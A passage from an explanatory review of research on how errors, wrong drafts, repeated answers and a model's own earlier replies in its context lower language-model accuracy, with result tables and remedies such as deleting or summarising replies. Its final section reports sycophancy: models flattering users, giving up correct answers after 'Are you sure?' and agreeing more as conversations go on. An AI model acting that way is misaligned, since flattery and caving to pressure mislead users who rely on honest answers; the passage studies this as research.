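Both changes put the correct value in the context, so its presence alone was not enough. Rewriting the history may have made it look as if there was nothing left to fix. But the truthful note also appeared in a different position and came from the user, and either difference could have contributed to its advantage.

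### How far the errors can build up

A simple model shows how self-conditioning could affect a long conversation. Let e be the error rate after a history with no errors, and let k measure how strongly past errors affect the next answer. At each turn,

error rate = e + k × (share of past answers that were wrong).

The error rate stops rising when it equals the share of past errors. If q is this common value, then q = e + kq, so q = e/(1 − k), provided e + k is below 1. The numbers below are invented for illustration, with e = 2%.

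| k | After 10 turns | After 100 turns | After 1,000 turns | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 3.6% | 3.9% | 4.0% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 6.7% | 9.4% | 11.6% | 20% |

With a k of 0.5, the error rate gets close to its limit, twice the starting rate, within 100 turns. With a k of 0.9, the limit is ten times the starting rate, and the error rate is still far from it after 1,000 turns. The share of past errors changes very slowly in a long history because each new answer is a small part of the total.

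Self-conditioning doesn't change the chance of a perfect run in this model, because it only takes effect after the first error. The chance of 100 correct answers in a row is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%, for every value of k. But the average number of errors in 100 turns rises from 2.0 when k is 0 to 3.8 when it is 0.5 and 8.2 when it is 0.9. Self-conditioning therefore matters most in tasks that can still succeed after a few mistakes, and makes no difference when a single error ruins the task, as in LeCun's argument.

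The average error rate rises here, unlike that of the perfect Bayesian imitator described earlier, because a correct history never takes it below e.

The prediction changes if the error rate depends on the number of past errors instead of their share. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes a model in which each expected past error adds a fixed amount, c, to the next error rate. The rate at turn t is then about e(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹, where e is the error rate at the first turn. If e is 2% and c is 0.05, the rate passes 20% at turn 49 and would reach 100% at about turn 82. The paper presents this formula as a rough guide and does not fit it to data.

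Measuring accuracy only at turn 100 can't show whether the share or the number of earlier errors matters more, because at a fixed length both increase together. The experiment with GPT-3.5 suggests that the number matters, at least at first. The share of errors in its injected histories was always 100%, yet ten wrong answers had a much larger effect than one. To separate the two in longer conversations, researchers could compare histories of 50 and 500 turns that each contain 10% errors, and use error-free histories of the same lengths to measure the effect of length.

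## Failed attempts and repeated wrong answers

In self-conditioning, the earlier errors are in other steps of a task, but a context can also contain a wrong answer to the same question the model has to answer. This happens when a user asks for another attempt, or when one AI agent passes its draft to another. The failed attempt can make the next one worse, even though developers often set up these exchanges expecting the model to learn from it.

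### One wrong draft

*Contextual drag* occurs when a failed attempt in a model's context makes similar errors more likely in its next attempt. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared how often 11 reasoning models solved problems from scratch and after reading one or two wrong drafts. The problems came from four mathematics contests, two sets of exam questions, a test of reasoning about computer code, and a number puzzle called the Game of 24. The drafts were real failed attempts by the three open models that did best on each task. The researchers kept only problems that those models solved some of the time. They prompted each model to check the draft step by step, declare it correct or incorrect, and then write a solution.

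The table shows accuracy from scratch and after one wrong draft. HMMT is the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | HMMT 2025 | GPQA | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% → 99.4% | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% → 84.8% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4% → 65.5% | 66.8% → 49.4% | 79.5% → 56.7% |
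| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% → 48.5% | 58.2% → 35.7% | 77.3% → 56.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7% → 36.9% | 57.6% → 34.2% | 78.5% → 43.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% → 20.5% | 47.0% → 16.9% | 78.3% → 41.6% |

Typical drops were 10 to 20 points, and some were much larger. A second wrong draft had mixed effects on the contests but usually lowered accuracy further on the other tasks. In the Game of 24, it lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy to 25.5%.

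GPT-5 lost at most 6.3 points on any contest, and Gemini 3 Pro at most 4. These small drops are uncertain because each contest contributed only 10 to 21 problems, and a single problem on the 2025 AIME was worth 7.7 points. The drafts also came from weaker models, whose mistakes may be easier for GPT-5 to spot than its own. The published scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro are identical in six of twelve cases, so some of them may be copying errors.

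The longer prompt is unlikely to explain the larger drops in accuracy. On the 2024 AIME, GPT-OSS-20B solved 51.9% of the problems from scratch, 17.5% after a wrong draft and 73.1% after a correct one. But a correct draft also gives the model the answer, which could mask some loss of accuracy from the longer prompt.

Part of the drop may be reasonable. On the full problem sets, the models that wrote the drafts were usually right, so a model unsure of the answer should give a draft some weight. The researchers supplied only wrong drafts, but the models had no way to detect this. Contextual drag is more clearly a fault if it continues after the model is told that the draft is wrong.

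### Measuring similarity to the draft

In the Game of 24, the player combines four given numbers to make 24, using each number once with addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. Any attempt can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and the operations where branches meet. The *tree edit distance* between two trees is the smallest number of single-item insertions, deletions and relabelings needed to turn one into the other.

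Suppose the numbers are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the draft is (1 + 2) × 3 × 4, which equals 36. Replacing the plus sign with a multiplication sign gives the correct solution 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, which is therefore at a distance of 1. Another correct solution, (1 + 3) × (2 + 4), is several changes away because it groups the numbers differently.

Cheng and colleagues found that solutions written after a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions written from scratch, even when they removed a line from the prompt that allowed the model to reuse sound ideas. Copying drafts that the model accepted as correct doesn't fully explain this, because the difference generally remained when the researchers looked only at answers in which the model had correctly declared the draft wrong. A model can therefore reject a draft and still take a similar approach in its next attempt.

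### Telling the model that the draft is wrong

In another test, the prompt stated several times that the draft was incorrect and told the model not to copy its answer. This helped some models a great deal. On the 2025 HMMT, Nemotron-32B's score rose from 65.5% to 77.1%, close to the 80.4% it scored from scratch. GPT-OSS-120B scored lower with the warning on all four contests, falling from 48.5% to 40.0% on the 2025 HMMT.

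On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, five of the six models tested did better with a wrong draft labelled as wrong than with no draft. Some of this gain probably came from the label ruling out one of the options. GPQA is also multiple-choice, so the label ruled out an option there too, but all six models still scored between 1.4 and 14.8 points lower than with no draft.

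Results also varied between models when they found the error themselves. In the answers where they had correctly rejected the draft, both Nemotron models scored higher than they did from scratch on all four contests. GPT-OSS-20B still scored only 28.5% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 51.9% from scratch. Counting only these answers should have raised its score, because a model is more likely to recognise a wrong draft on a problem it can solve. Failing to notice the error therefore can't fully explain GPT-OSS-20B's decline.

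### Repeated revision and two remedies

Repeated revision could make a model steadily worse if each wrong draft leads to another. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B revise its latest solution over several rounds. Its accuracy gradually fell, while a majority vote among independent attempts became more accurate with more attempts. They report this decline only for this model, which was among the worst affected by wrong drafts.

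The first of two attempted remedies cleans up the draft before the model uses it. In the better version, the model writes a general strategy without seeing the draft, keeps only the steps of the draft that fit the strategy, and then solves the problem. This raised GPT-OSS-20B's score on GPQA from 16.9% to 43.7%, close to the 47.0% it scored from scratch. But it at least doubles the compute required, and a fresh start uses less. Across three tasks and six models, models scored lower with the cleaned-up draft than from scratch in 13 of 18 comparisons.

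The second remedy is fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on 80,000 examples in which a model checks a draft, reuses it if it is correct, and otherwise solves the problem as if the draft were not there. Accuracy after a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on the 2024 AIME, but by only 2 to 7 points on the other contests. The model also became worse at using correct drafts. With a correct draft, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 73.1% to 50.6%, about what the original model scored with no draft. On the 2025 AIME, the trained model lost most of the benefit of correct drafts, and wrong drafts still lowered its accuracy nearly as much as before.

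### The same wrong answer several times

A bare answer can have a similar effect to a draft containing a whole line of reasoning. *Pigeonholing* is the narrowing of a model's answers towards one already in the context, whether right or wrong. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of it with ten models in *Pigeonholing*. In one, the user suggests a wrong answer along with the question. In the other, an injected history shows the user asking the question and the assistant giving the same wrong answer, between one and ten times. The user then asks again, without ever saying that the answer is wrong.

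On 43 problems about shapes, two wrong assistant answers lowered accuracy by an average of 37%, and one wrong suggestion from the user lowered it by 39%. These are relative changes, and they varied widely between models. After the wrong assistant answers, GPT-4.1 fell from 45.6% to 16.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 84.6% to 79.3%.

Nam and colleagues tested coding on 50 problems that each model had failed on its first try. Coding performance dropped by 36% after five wrong assistant solutions and by 45% after a wrong suggestion from the user. Because these problems are near the limit of a model's ability, the results are weak evidence about code that it normally gets right.

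More repetitions did more damage. The next table gives average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests for three small open models.

| Model | No earlier answer | One wrong answer | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 59% | 52% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58% | 48% | 41% | 38% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41% | 24% | 19% | 16% |

The injected answers contained no working, so a model might copy their short form and stop reasoning, as some models did in the running-total task. That could lower accuracy even if the model ignored the answers themselves. On SocialIQA, a test of everyday social reasoning, the researchers allowed only eight tokens per answer, too few for any reasoning, and Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy still fell from 70.0% to 51.9% after five wrong answers.

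The models' wrong answers are more direct evidence of copying. GPQA questions have three wrong options, and Nam and colleagues injected one of them at random, so about a third of a model's mistakes would match it by chance. Across seven open models, 45% to 87% of mistakes matched the injected answer after two repetitions, and 75% to 99% did after ten. After a single wrong suggestion from the user, the share ranged from 35%, hardly above chance, to 89%.

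The models' answers also became less varied. Nam and colleagues asked each model the same GPQA questions 50 times and measured the entropy of its answers over the four options, which is 2 bits when they are evenly spread. Llama-3.1-8B's entropy fell from 1.16 bits with no earlier answer to 0.68 after five wrong answers and 0.48 after ten. After ten wrong answers, Gemma-2-9B gave the same answer every time. Correct answers in the context lowered entropy by similar amounts, so the drop doesn't depend on the earlier answers being wrong.

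They also report that, for most of the small models, initial success on a problem does little to predict whether a wrong answer repeated many times will mislead the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception. Its accuracy on a problem before and after the wrong answers had a correlation of 0.73, so it mostly kept solving the problems it could already solve. For GPT-4.1, the correlation was 0.13.

### Lost variety and reversed opinions

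A correct example can also be a disadvantage if the user wants alternatives. Nam and colleagues took five coding problems and wrote an unusual solution to each. One solution checked whether a single swap could turn three letters into "abc" by listing all six possible orders in a table. The models wrote 50 programs per problem. Without an example, 5% of the programs used the same approach as the researchers' solution. The share rose to 41% when that solution appeared five times as the assistant's earlier answer, and to 55% when the user suggested it. (The paper reports these two figures as 20% and 28%, but those appear to be average counts out of 50.) Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote an identical program all 50 times for three of the five problems.

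Answers to open questions from real users also became less varied, though the effect varied by model. After Gemini 2.5 Pro was shown one of its own earlier answers five times, the average number of differently worded responses in 50 attempts fell from 49 to 8. For GPT-4.1, it fell only from 48 to 46.

The same pattern extends to opinions. The researchers asked three models to answer yes or no to 56 debatable claims, such as whether employers should be allowed to track their staff. By default, each model gave its usual answer more than 95% of the time. Responses switched to the opposite answer 28% of the time when the injected history showed the assistant giving that answer, and 18% of the time when the user claimed to believe it strongly.

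Nam and colleagues infer that models can defer more to their supposed earlier answers than to the user. However, the comparison is uneven because the history contained two assistant answers and only one user statement. GPT-4.1 reacted almost equally to both sources, at 21% and 20%. The answers were also single letters, which models copy especially readily.

### Training on mistakes

Nam and colleagues tried to make models more resistant to wrong answers in their context, using reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. They put wrong answers into the training prompts, so a model earned the reward only if it didn't follow them. On tests with wrong answers in the context, accuracy was 43% to 60% higher, in relative terms, than after the same training without the wrong answers. The gains were uneven, and Qwen3-4B did not improve on the tests of logical reasoning.

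The training may have taught some models to avoid whatever answer is in the context. After training, Gemma-2-2B scored only 14.1% on GPQA with no wrong answers in the context but 33.8% with three, close to the 33.3% expected from ruling out one option and guessing among the other three. A model that had learned to ignore wrong answers would score about the same in both cases. Avoiding earlier answers would be harmful whenever they were right, and Nam and colleagues don't report testing the trained models with correct answers in the context.

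The training also did not reliably improve self-correction. When the models made several attempts of their own, Qwen3-4B reached 54.0% on GPQA by the third, the same as before training. Gemma-2-2B gained more. Nam and colleagues point out that resisting a wrong answer only restores the ability a model already had. A model that fails on its first attempt often can't solve the problem anyway.

Another difficulty is that a model's own mistakes differ from the ones researchers insert. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained small models on worked solutions to multiplication problems and 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the solutions contained artificial errors, each followed by a note flagging the mistake and then the correct step. On Sudoku, one model flagged 94% of artificial errors, but only 8% of errors made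 by a version of itself trained without artificial errors. Even when the models flagged a mistake, they often repeated it as the correction.

In the multiplication task, the artificial errors included at least 95% of the exact mistakes the models made, so unfamiliar types of error can't explain the failure there. The context of an error seems to matter, because a model makes its own mistakes where it assigns a high probability to the wrong step, and it may well do so again when correcting the mistake. The trained maze model that kept choosing the same corridor had a fixed bias of this kind.

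Teaching models to correct errors during pretraining may work better than teaching them afterwards. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch on synthetic grade-school math problems. Models trained on solutions with errors that were immediately corrected became more accurate than models trained only on correct solutions, even when about half of the steps had an inserted error. Light fine-tuning taught a model trained only on correct solutions to detect errors, but not to correct them. The model did learn to correct errors when all its weights were fine-tuned on enough examples, though Ye and colleagues consider this closer to continued pretraining.

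### Recovering from a corrupted step

Other experiments found that models can recover from an error planted in their own reasoning. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had each of seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution. A separate model, Llama 3.1 405B, then inserted an error, such as a misplaced decimal point, and the original model continued from there as if it had written the error itself. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B calculated overtime at 1.5 times the hourly rate, then corrected the multiplier to the 1.2 given in the problem.

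The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MATH-500, a set of harder ones.

| Model | GSM8K, no error | GSM8K, with error | MATH-500, no error | MATH-500, with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 91.9% | 90.0% |
| QwQ-32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 85.5% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 75.0% | 52.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 85.1% | 54.0% |
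| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 57.8% | 25.4% |
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 59.0% | 18.0% |

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, recovered almost completely. The other six models lost an average of 61.6 points on GSM8K. QwQ, the only other reasoning model, recovered far less often, at 24.0% on GSM8K, when a different model had written the opening. Silver and colleagues suggest that QwQ's self-checking depends on a familiar writing style.

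Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a similar test on three smaller models, using only problems that the models had solved correctly. They changed one step of the correct solution, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. Gemma-2-9B followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on general-knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The last figure is probably too high, because human annotators who checked a sample judged far fewer of the answers wrong. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had lower rates on the last two sets, 2.7% and 16.8%.

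In the remaining cases, the model either corrected the error openly or continued as if the step had been right. Jia and Mu could not reliably measure how often each happened, because the share that continued without comment ranged from 4% to 89% depending on the instructions they gave the model that classified the responses. But a model can recover without openly correcting the error. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports that reasoning models often give the right final answer when their chain of thought contains an injected error.

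On GSM8K, the two experiments found very different results for similar models. Gemma 2 9B almost always recovered from the inserted error in Jia and Mu's experiment, while the larger Gemma 2 27B rarely did in Silver and colleagues' experiment. The kind of error inserted may explain much of the difference. Jia and Mu altered a number or an operation in a single step, and the rest of the solution may not have depended on it. Silver and colleagues had a capable model choose the error, which could more easily affect everything that followed.

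A whole line of wrong reasoning is harder for a model to recover from than one wrong step. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, inserted complete chains of thought into the reasoning of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Some chains reached a wrong answer, and others solved an unrelated problem. Both kinds severely reduced accuracy. The models could usually recognise the unrelated reasoning when asked about it separately, but they tended to continue it when it appeared as their own. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after a wrong solution helped considerably, but accuracy stayed well below what the models achieved when starting from scratch.

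Finding an error also doesn't guarantee that a model will fix it. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) reports that four open models solved fewer than 40% of problems even when told where the error was.

### When reasoning protects a model

Reasoning removed self-conditioning in Qwen3 models on the running-total task. However, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the 2025 AIME fell from 54.8% to 31.3% after a single wrong draft, even with reasoning. Since the models belong to the same family, differences between the tasks probably explain the different results.

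In the running-total task, the errors were in earlier steps, and the model could recalculate the total without relying on them, using simple lookups and additions. A wrong draft, by contrast, is about the current problem, and the prompt told the model to study the draft. The contest problems were also hard enough that the model often had no reliable answer of its own to compare with the draft.

The difficulty of the problem seems to matter as well as the subject of the error. The corrupted steps in DeepSeek-R1's solutions also concerned the current problem, but R1 could solve nearly all of those problems unaided, and it recovered almost every time. Reasoning therefore seems to protect a model mainly when the model can solve the problem without relying on the faulty text.

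## What the assistant's own turns do to a conversation

In most of those experiments, researchers supplied the wrong answers. In an ordinary chat, a model can produce them itself, because users often start with an incomplete request and the model may answer before it has all the details. Models might do better if chat software left some of their earlier replies out of the context.

### The same task in pieces

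In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one at a time. In one problem, the model has to work out how long Jay needs to build up 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and gives the numbers in later messages. Other tasks included writing code, database queries and summaries.

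Across 15 models, splitting the instructions across messages lowered scores by an average of 39%, and every model did worse on every task. With all the pieces listed in one message, models kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the drop. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others.

Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times to distinguish a loss of ability from a loss of reliability. *Aptitude* is the 90th percentile of a model's scores on an instruction, and *unreliability* is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Suppose a model's average over ten problems falls from 90% to 60%. If it now solves six problems every time and the other four never, it has lost aptitude. If it instead solves nine of them in six or seven runs out of ten and never solves the tenth, its aptitude is still 90%, but it has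 become unreliable. In their experiment, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%, so the models could usually still do the task, but their success varied much more from run to run.

Lowering the temperature did not fix this. With the temperature at zero for both GPT-4o and the simulated user, unreliability was about 30 points with split instructions, compared with 2.8 points for GPT-4o when it received complete instructions. Small differences early in a conversation apparently grew much larger as it continued.

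Early guesses may be part of the reason. In coding and mathematics, conversations averaged 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Laban and colleagues scored each conversation by its best attempt, so an early wrong attempt did not directly lower the score. But this is a correlation, and models may answer early on problems they misunderstand. Even correct final programs were 27% longer than those written from complete instructions, which suggests that they contained parts of earlier attempts.

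The researchers also tried reminding the model of the user's earlier messages. The table shows average scores on four tasks.

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece at a time | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One at a time, with each message repeating the earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One at a time, then a final message with all the pieces | 66.5 | 76.6 |

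Even when a final message listed all the pieces, both models scored 14 to 18 points lower than they did with the same list in a new chat. Scattered information can't explain that gap, so something in the preceding conversation must have lowered the scores. The model's own replies could be the cause, but the final message also told the model that its earlier solutions were wrong.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes the drop to a gap between what users intend and what models understand. This gap could lower scores even if the model never read its earlier replies. Removing those replies shows how much they contribute to the drop.

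### Removing the replies

Li and colleagues used the same split instructions with five models. Splitting lowered scores by between 0.137 (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 0.224 (Qwen3-14B) on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing the assistant's earlier turns with "Acknowledged" raised scores by only 0.027 across 2,973 conversations, about a seventh of the average loss.

This small average combines large effects in both directions. Replacing the replies raised tool-call scores by 0.223, with gains in all five models, but lowered coding scores in four of the five. Across all tasks, DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.149, while the other models' scores rose. On tasks marked right or wrong, the replacement turned 50.9% of failures into successes (303 conversations) and 14.7% of successes into failures (195 conversations). The counts are closer than the percentages because there were originally more than twice as many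 successes as failures. Some of these outcomes would also have changed if the model had answered again without the replacement.

The gains are more consistent when the earlier replies contain nothing the model needs. In *The Cost of Conversation*, Suresh, Sonale and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to identify an object or moment in a video from several clues. Models kept 97.0% of their original accuracy when the clues came as a list in one message, and 75.2% when they came one per turn. The video frames stayed in the context throughout. Newer models also lost accuracy, although o3 and Grok-4.3 lost much less than GPT-5.4.

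Suresh and colleagues then edited the histories of six models and had each write its final answer again. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

| Model | Replies kept | Replies deleted | Replies changed to "Noted." | Replies kept, full question repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.2 | 53.8 | 55.1 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.6 | 50.8 | 47.1 | 46.2 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 40.4 | 52.5 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
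| InternVL3.5-8B | 35.1 | 45.1 | 42.5 | 46.8 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 22.4 | 24.8 | 21.7 | 25.8 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 20.8 | 27.1 | 7.9 | 26.9 |

Deleting the replies helped all six models but recovered only part of the loss. Repeating the full question also helped all six, so spreading the clues over several messages contributed to the loss too. A placeholder is not always a neutral replacement, since changing the replies to "Noted." sharply lowered Kimi's accuracy, perhaps because the model copied the short replies instead of answering.

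Planting a wrong guess in the history lowered accuracy by 2.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 28.9 points for Qwen3-VL-8B. This test gives more direct evidence of an in-context consistency effect, because it changes the earlier reply's content instead of removing the reply.

### Editing one turn

Li and colleagues developed *Turn Surgery* to find which replies mattered, since replacing every reply can't show this. They replace a single assistant turn with "Acknowledged", leave everything before it unchanged, and resend the user's recorded messages so the model rewrites all its later replies. They did this for each earlier assistant turn in 237 conversations where splitting the instruction had lowered the score, which gave 1,440 usable results.

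In an average conversation, 31.5% of the edits raised the final score, 57.6% made no difference and 10.8% lowered it. At least one edit helped in 63.7% of the conversations, and in two-thirds of those, several edits did. On tasks marked right or wrong, editing a single turn could change failure to success in 48.4% of conversations.

These figures overstate the influence of individual turns, because each conversation was edited about six times and each edit also gave the model a new attempt at a task that had gone badly. Li and colleagues compared the edits in 40 of Qwen3-14B's conversations with unedited reruns. Relative to the reruns, editing raised scores by 0.085 on average, helping in 57 of 219 cases and hurting in 35. The average gain in the full set, which had no such comparison, was 0.148.

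The influential turns had no typical position. Editing earlier turns helped slightly more (correlation −0.14), and distance from the final message made almost no difference. In Qwen3-14B, the amount of attention on a turn also did not predict whether editing it would help. A simple rule such as deleting the oldest replies would therefore miss many harmful turns and remove some useful ones.

### Real conversations

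Split instructions are an artificial test, because all the messages belong to one task and the user never changes the subject. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) used 350 real conversations with 5 to 10 exchanges each. They gave four models, including GPT-5.2, different amounts of the history and had them answer each user message after the first. GPT-5 then compared each answer with the one written with the full history, judging its quality and whether it stayed on topic.

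| What the model could read besides the current message | Comparable quality to full history | Comparable at staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| User messages and one-sentence summaries of the replies | 3 of 4 models | 4 of 4 |
| Only the last exchange | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| User messages without the replies | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | None | None |

Using the summaries and the last exchange often worked about as well as using the full history, with about an eighth of the context. This comparison is loose, however, because the researchers treated modest differences in win rates as negligible. The judge agreed with a human rater on quality in 74 of 80 cases, but the rater was one of the researchers.

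So little history was enough partly because 36.4% of the later user messages were new requests that made sense on their own. Another 30.5% gave specific feedback, such as asking for Python instead of Java, which a model could often follow by starting again. The remaining 33.1% referred to an earlier message without giving specific feedback. In one conversation, the user asked for references and then wrote that the second one wasn't working. The model couldn't identify that reference without the earlier reply.

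Despite the paper's title, other models wrote the replies used in the main test. When Huang and colleagues used each model's own replies instead, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-4B still answered better with them than without, but GPT-OSS-20B and a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 did better without them.

### Context pollution

Huang and colleagues use the term *context pollution* for errors, fabrications or habits of style that carry over from earlier replies into later ones. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check 729 of GPT-5.2's answers, and it found pollution in 14.3% of the answers and 39.3% of the conversations. In the most common type, GPT-5.2 continued with an earlier task or assumption instead of following the user's latest instruction. Incorrect code and false facts were also common.

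In one case, GPT-5.2 wrote code to plot data using a method called UMAP, with a setting suited to that method. When the user asked for t-SNE instead, the model kept the setting, which caused a bug. In another, Qwen3-4B had to work out the income from selling planks cut from an 80-foot tree. Before the user gave the other details, it assumed the tree was a cylinder 10 inches across and calculated its volume. It used that volume in every later step and arrived at $97.80. Without its earlier replies, it gave the correct answer, $96.

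To rule out context length as the cause, Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. All 96 cases of the three most common kinds disappeared. But this result was almost guaranteed, because the unrelated text contained no relevant error to carry over. Some cases might also have disappeared if the model had answered again with its original history. In one of these tests, GPT-5.2 apologised for the "unrelated garbage text" in its earlier replies, apparently mistaking the inserted text for its own.

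### What the next turn needs

These experiments separate two things an earlier reply can pass on: content the next turn needs, such as a fact, a decision or a piece of code, and habits it merely inherits, such as a premature guess, a format or an error. Removing replies tends to help when the user's messages already contain everything necessary, as in the video questions, but does harm when the user refers to something only the assistant wrote.

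The coding results don't fit this division neatly. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the user's messages eventually contained the whole specification, and the models' earlier drafts added no missing facts. Most models still did worse without those drafts.

A single reply can also contain both errors and material the user still needs. In one conversation that Huang and colleagues examined, a user was developing a program that should keep a population of 10 individuals. GPT-4 kept adjusting the same faulty lines, so its changes reduced the number to 2, raised it to 8, then reduced it to 2 again. Deleting its replies would have removed these failed repairs, but also the program the user wanted to fix. The user finally asked for a summary to paste into a new chat.

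### Deleting, summarising and restarting

Deleting replies does almost no harm and shortens the context, as in the running-total task, but it makes some follow-up questions impossible to answer. Software could try to delete replies only when the model won't need them. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to make this choice for GPT-5.2, and it kept over 99% of the full history's performance with 87% of the tokens. The reduction in tokens was modest because it was hard to predict when the replies would help.

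Summaries of the assistant's earlier replies keep the main points and discard most of the wording that a model might copy. In one conversation, the user asked for a new function, and a model with the full history reused an old one, while the same model with one-sentence summaries wrote the right one. But each summary requires an extra call to the model and loses details such as exact code. A summary can also preserve an error, especially if the error is the main point of the reply.

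For AI agents, clearing old material may matter more than summarising it. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in eight simulated environments, including mazes, games and an online shop. Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 with its full history and 68.9 when the software periodically deleted all but the latest round. Adding summaries of the deleted rounds gave 68.8, so the summaries contributed little. But clearing the history also deletes what the agent has learned about its surroundings. GPT-4o-mini did best with its full history on household tasks and in the online shop, although periodic clearing gave it the highest overall average.

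Laban and colleagues recommend that when a conversation is going badly, users ask the model to collect all the requirements into one instruction and paste it into a new chat. Their results with all the requirements in one message suggest that this could recover most of the lost performance. But those lists were complete, whereas a model may leave out a requirement or include one of its own assumptions. Users have to check the list, and they lose any useful work they don't copy across. Telling the model in advance that the user's instructions may be incomplete takes less effort, but it raised scores by only about 1%.

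Training could make some of this editing unnecessary. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained models with 3 to 14 billion weights to respond to split instructions as they would to complete ones. The trained models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance and largely kept their ability to answer complete instructions.

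## How agreement with the user grows over a conversation

An assistant's earlier agreement with a user can lead it to agree again, just as earlier errors can lead to more errors. Suppose a user blames a colleague for a late project, the assistant takes the user's side, and the user then asks whether to demand the colleague's dismissal. If the assistant supports that too, its first reply may have influenced its second. But it could also have agreed because the user insisted, or because it tended to agree from the start.

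*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates three behaviours: *sycophantic agreement*, which is repeating a user's false claim; *genuine agreement*, which is repeating a true one; and *sycophantic praise*, which is flattering the user ("You are brilliant") whether or not the claim is right. The tests include only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, because it might otherwise repeat a false claim out of ignorance rather than sycophancy.

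Sycophancy amplification is an increase in sycophancy during a conversation. A model whose rate of excessive agreement rises from 5% to 15% shows amplification, even though it is less sycophantic than a model that agrees far too often from the first message and stays at that level. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) reports that over five turns of persuasion, models moved to the user's side in 51.0% of conversations with direct questioning and 36.3% with indirect questioning. Indirect questioning still produced more sycophancy in total because models conceded the user's arguments from the first turn, which left little room for further movement.

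### Why models agree in the first place

Developers usually finish training a chatbot with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the chatbot learns to write answers that this second model scores highly. If people sometimes choose an answer that agrees with them over a more accurate one, the chatbot learns to agree. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) credits this common explanation to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Mrinank Sharma and others, 2023). According to Jain and colleagues, Sharma's paper also showed that models often changed correct answers to factual questions after a rebuttal such as "Are you sure?"

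This can explain why a model agrees too much and why it can change its answer when the user is displeased, but not why agreement would grow over a conversation.

### Four ways a conversation could raise agreement

| Possible cause | How it would work | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated pressure | The user's objections add up until the model gives in | Many objections or few, in conversations of equal length |
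| The model's own earlier agreement | The model continues the pattern set by its replies | Identical user messages, with earlier replies that agree or disagree |
| Inferences about the user | The model works out the user's opinions or expertise and adapts to them | Conversations that reveal the user's views, or don't |
| Length | The model's trained habits weaken as the context grows | Different amounts of unrelated text |

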